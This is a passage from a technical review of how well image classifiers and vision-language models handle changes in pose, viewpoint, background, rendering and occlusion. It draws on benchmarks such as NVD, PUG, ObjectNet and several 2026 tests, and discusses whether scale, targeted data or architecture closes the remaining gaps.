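| Large, 198 million | ImageNet-22k | 43.1 | 36.3 | 67.6 | 61.4 |

The extra data raised Swin Base's accuracy from 22.7% to 31.5% and ConvNeXt Base's from 23.5% to 34.0%, with no change in network size. Without the extra data, size had little effect. Going from Tiny to Base more than triples the number of parameters, but Swin gained only 1.6 points and ConvNeXt lost 1.2. ConvNeXt's top-five accuracy rose, so the larger network's top prediction may just have been the table under the object more often. With the extra pretraining data, going from Base to Large added 9.1 points for ConvNeXt and 4.8 for Swin.

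Size seems to help only when there is enough data, as in the artificial tasks of Redhardt and colleagues, but the table is not enough to confirm this because Base is the only size that appears both with and without pretraining. A factorial design would also need a Large network without pretraining and a Tiny one with it.

The comparison doesn't separate the amount of data from its variety either, since ImageNet-22k has more images and more categories, and pretraining on it also means more training. An experiment could isolate variety by training on a subset of ImageNet-22k that covers all of its categories but has only as many images as ImageNet-1k, for the same number of steps.

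The gains may also reflect better recognition in general rather than robustness to changes in the scene. Pretraining raised Swin Base's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 83.5% to 85.2%. That is a much smaller gain than the 8.8 points on NVD, but the share of errors it removed is about the same:

$$\frac{85.2-83.5}{100-83.5}\approx 10\%,\qquad \frac{31.5-22.7}{100-22.7}\approx 11\%$$

The conserved-prediction rate is a better measure of robustness. Ruiz and colleagues report that on average it also rose with network size and the amount of training data for every kind of variation they tested.

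### Web-trained models in PUG

ImageNet-22k is small next to web-scale data. In 2023, *PUG* compared ImageNet classifiers with models trained on up to two billion images. The table gives accuracy in percent on the paper's ImageNet dataset for every factor except lighting, which an earlier section covered. The camera and pose columns are averages over the three axes of rotation. Brackets show the pretraining data where the paper lists a dataset larger than the usual ImageNet.

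| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera | Pose | Size | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 83.6 | 47.8 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (400 million) | 72.8 | 42.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 (142 million) | 84.5 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 36.2 | 32.5 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 32.8 |
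| ViT-B (ImageNet-21k) | 84.3 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2 billion) | 66.6 | 33.2 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 34.7 | 26.0 |
| BiT (300 million, JFT-300M) | 80.3 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 37.3 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (400 million) | 62.9 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 40.1 | 34.4 | 24.4 |
| FLAVA (70 million) | 75.5 | 24.2 | 21.3 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 21.9 |

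The models trained on the most data did not perform best. Swin outperformed CLIP ViT-L/14 on every factor except texture. BiT, pretrained on Google's private JFT-300M collection, was only slightly better than ResNet-50 on camera, pose and size, and clearly worse on texture and background.

Part of Swin's lead probably comes from having trained on exactly the categories in the test, whereas CLIP had to match each image to category names. On ImageNet photographs, Swin leads CLIP ViT-L/14 by 10.8 points, more than on any of the rendered factors in the table. CLIP therefore lost no more points than Swin in moving from photographs to these renderings.

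Among CLIP models trained on the same 400 million images, ViT-L/14 scored between 6.7 and 11.3 points higher than ViT-B/32. ViT-L/14 is larger, but it also divides each image into 256 patches instead of 49, so it receives finer detail.

More data had a less consistent effect. When the LAION training data grew from 400 million images to 2 billion, ViT-B/32 gained 0.3 to 2.1 points. A supplementary table shows that ViT-L/14 lost 1.7 to 5.0 points, although its accuracy on ImageNet photographs rose by 2.5. The training runs may have differed in other ways, but a fivefold increase in web images did not guarantee better results on these factors.

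Bordes and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. The correlations ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll. However, the published p-values correspond to only nine models. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

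Across the ten networks in NVD, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on rendered scenes is about 0.89. Those networks have similar designs and training methods and learned the same labels, while PUG's models differ from one another in all these ways. ImageNet accuracy may therefore be a useful guide to accuracy on rendered scenes only when comparing models from the same family.

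### How far rendering shift limits the PUG result

All the PUG scores are raw accuracies, so they include the effect of any rendering shift. When Bordes and colleagues considered this problem for ResNet-101, they found that the model correctly classified at least one image in each of 148 of the 151 categories. They assume that its failures in those categories are probably due to the changed factors.

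One success is weak evidence that a mesh is good. "Locomotive" passes the check with an accuracy of 0.31%, or about one image in 320, while "soccer ball" passes with 100%. The locomotives may well be poor meshes that the network recognised once by luck. The dataset includes a plain view of each object, so researchers could calculate the conserved-prediction rate from the published images.

Rendering shift may favour the web-trained models, since the web is full of drawings, game screenshots and product renderings. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that CLIP and similar models were more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Noisy Student, by contrast, scored 88.4% on ImageNet but only 74.9% on ImageNet-R. If CLIP's advantage extends to game-engine images, rendering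 shift cannot explain why it scored below Swin, and may have hidden part of its weakness. But paintings and Unreal scenes differ from photographs in different ways, so this argument is only suggestive.

### ObjectNet, from 2019 to 2025

Photographs avoid rendering shift. For *ObjectNet*, a test set released in 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse on the shared categories than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap stayed large.

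Some of the gap had little to do with pose. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) found that cropping the images to the object consistently improved accuracy, so clutter or the choice between several objects must have caused some of the errors. Accuracy was still poor after cropping. Borji also judged that many of the images are hard even for people, so a perfect score is unrealistic.

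Barbu and colleagues doubted that larger datasets would be enough. They cited evidence that performance grows only with the logarithm of dataset size, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. They also noted that rare situations stay rare in a larger dataset.

Web-trained models have nevertheless improved a great deal on ObjectNet. In 2021, the model in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* beat CLIP and a similar model by 6.6%, although it gained more than 8% on most of the other robustness tests. By April 2025, a model from Meta that had not trained on ObjectNet's labels reached 87.1% on the categories shared with ImageNet, compared with 83.2% on ImageNet itself. The ImageNet score is lower partly because ImageNet has many more categories to confuse, so the difference doesn't mean that unusual poses have become easier than ordinary ones.

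The Meta study, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also helps to separate the causes. It started from an ordinary CLIP model and changed the training method step by step, while keeping the 2.3 billion images and total computation fixed. Five of the changes, including larger batches and a better way of encoding positions in the image, each raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points and average accuracy on six tests, mostly of robustness, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Another change, heavier use of random crops, flips and shifts in brightness and colour, raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. None of these edits shows the back of an object, so the gain probably came from better handling of framing and dim light.

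Bolya and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training techniques can improve robustness. Their experiment supports only the claim about training techniques, because they did not vary the data. They trained models of three sizes, and accuracy on ObjectNet rose more steeply with size under the new training method than under the old one.

Further training on videos with their titles and descriptions raised the model's ObjectNet score from 85.8% to 87.1% but left its ImageNet score of 83.3% almost unchanged. Videos often show an object from several sides, which could explain the difference, but these also added new objects, places and text. Training another copy of the model on a single frame from each video, with the same text, would show whether the extra views mattered.

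A high ObjectNet score, averaged over random poses, can hide a failure at a particular pose, although researchers could use the pictures' labels for rotation, background and viewpoint to break the score down. A model might also score well because it was trained on some of the pictures, which have been online since 2019 and could be in a web-scale training set. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that developers could find copies in their data.

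### What the newest models still get wrong

By late 2026, the best vision-language models answer most simple questions about images correctly, but not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

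The top five models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when the score required consistent success over repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Some of this drop is expected because the stricter score gives a model more chances to fail. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and would name a mug correctly at all 24 angles of a rotation test 48% of the time.

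Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols, possibly because a model usually converts the image into features before it starts to reason. If the features don't record whether a mug is steaming, further reasoning cannot recover that detail.

Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts partly for their difficulty. Each original prompt had to make at least one of five early-2026 models fail in at least one of four attempts, so the error rates don't apply to simple visual questions in general. The test also doesn't vary viewpoint, background or occlusion in a controlled way, so it cannot show whether any of them caused the errors.

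*HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 questions that people answer easily, with tasks ranging from reading text to tracking objects. The paper notes that a low score reveals a gap, but testing whether more data would close it requires a training experiment.

Newer tests of spatial ability give mixed results. In *FlowBench*, models without any 3D input answered questions about distance thresholds, such as how many objects lie near another one. GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 80.6% with little reasoning, and people got 71.3%. By contrast, *Rotated, but How Far?* reports that nine open-source models averaged only 28.5% when predicting how an object would look after a given rotation. They scored 49.9% on the easier task of picking out a named view, such as the front.

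### Scale, targeted data or a different design

Researchers disagree about what would remove the remaining weaknesses. The case for scale rests on results like those for ImageNet-22k and ObjectNet, where general training on more images brought large gains on unusual scenes without specific training for them. *FlowBench* may be another example, but it notes that its evaluation cannot show whether scale, data or something else is responsible.

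Two findings count against the simplest version of this view. The first is that two CLIP models did worse or hardly better with five times as many images. The second, from Shifman and Weiss as cited by Lilova and colleagues, is that shifting an image by a single pixel changed the predictions of models such as CLIP and DINOv2 in up to 40% of cases. These models were still sensitive to framing even though their web-scale training had included an enormous number of differently framed pictures.

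Other researchers argue that models need data aimed at the weakness. Omniview-Tuning, a method from 2024, fine-tunes models like CLIP on captioned pictures of objects from many angles, training them to produce similar features for different views of the same object. Ruan and colleagues made classifiers less sensitive to viewpoint by training them on the viewpoints that caused errors. The large gains in *Ultimate3D*, described earlier, also came from targeted synthetic images.

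Good evidence supports this approach for the particular factor in the training data, but it is less certain that the benefit extends to new objects. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on bad poses, it still misclassified most random poses of new objects, though they used very few meshes. The experiments on unseen combinations suggest that variety matters more than the number of images, so training on very many objects from a few angles may help more than training on a few objects from every angle.

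Architecture and training objective can matter as much as data. The large ConvNeXt and Swin networks have almost the same size, training data and ImageNet accuracy, but differ by 6.8 points on NVD. That is not much less than the 8.8 points Swin Base gained from ImageNet-22k.

Lilova and colleagues compared seven models of nearly the same size, all versions of ViT-B. DINO, trained on the usual ImageNet without labels, beat CLIP when the examples covered several angles and came close when they covered only one, although CLIP was trained on hundreds of times as many images. Lilova and colleagues suggest that DINO's objective helps because it rewards consistent features across altered copies of an image. DINOv3, the most accurate of the seven, combines a similar objective with far more data.

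The evidence that models need more processing time is weaker. Ollikka and colleagues found that people benefit from extra time with rotated objects. But extra reasoning did little to improve models' answers to visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Claude Fable 5.1 beat people in *FlowBench* with its reasoning set low. Both model results concern reasoning after the image has been encoded, so they do not rule out a benefit from looking again, for example by zooming in on the relevant part.

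### Which gaps have closed

The table compares the most recent results for each kind of test. The years matter because a model from 2024 is several generations old.

| Test | Latest result | State of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with varied pose and background | 87.1% on shared ObjectNet categories (2025) | much narrower than in 2019 |
| Rotated objects, choice of two labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash within about 1 point of people (2024) | nearly closed for the best model |
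| Spatial relations and distances | GPT-6 Astra ahead of people in *FlowBench* (2026) | closed on these questions |
| How far an object has turned | open-source models near guessing (2026) | open, but narrower for commercial models |
| Objects on mismatched backgrounds | a loss of 9 to 19 points in 35 classifiers (2026) | open for classifiers, unmeasured for the newest vision-language models |
| Naming partly hidden objects | the best Swin within 3 points of people (2024) | narrow, but with no result for the newest models |
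| Describing what an occluder hides | Gemini 2.5 Pro 27 points behind people (2025) | wide in 2025, in need of a new test |
| Coloured light | at most 19.1% in *PUG* (2023) | unknown for current models |

The benchmarks built from controlled renderings have either the oldest results or the narrowest choice of models. NVD's published scores date from 2022 and PUG's from 2023. MAPS is from 2026, but its main comparison covers 20 classifiers trained on ImageNet. None of the three includes results for a leading vision-language model of late 2026. Anyone testing such a model would have to decide how it should answer, because choosing between two labels may be too easy and a free description can be correct without matching the ImageNet label. The reference condition should also use the same answer format.
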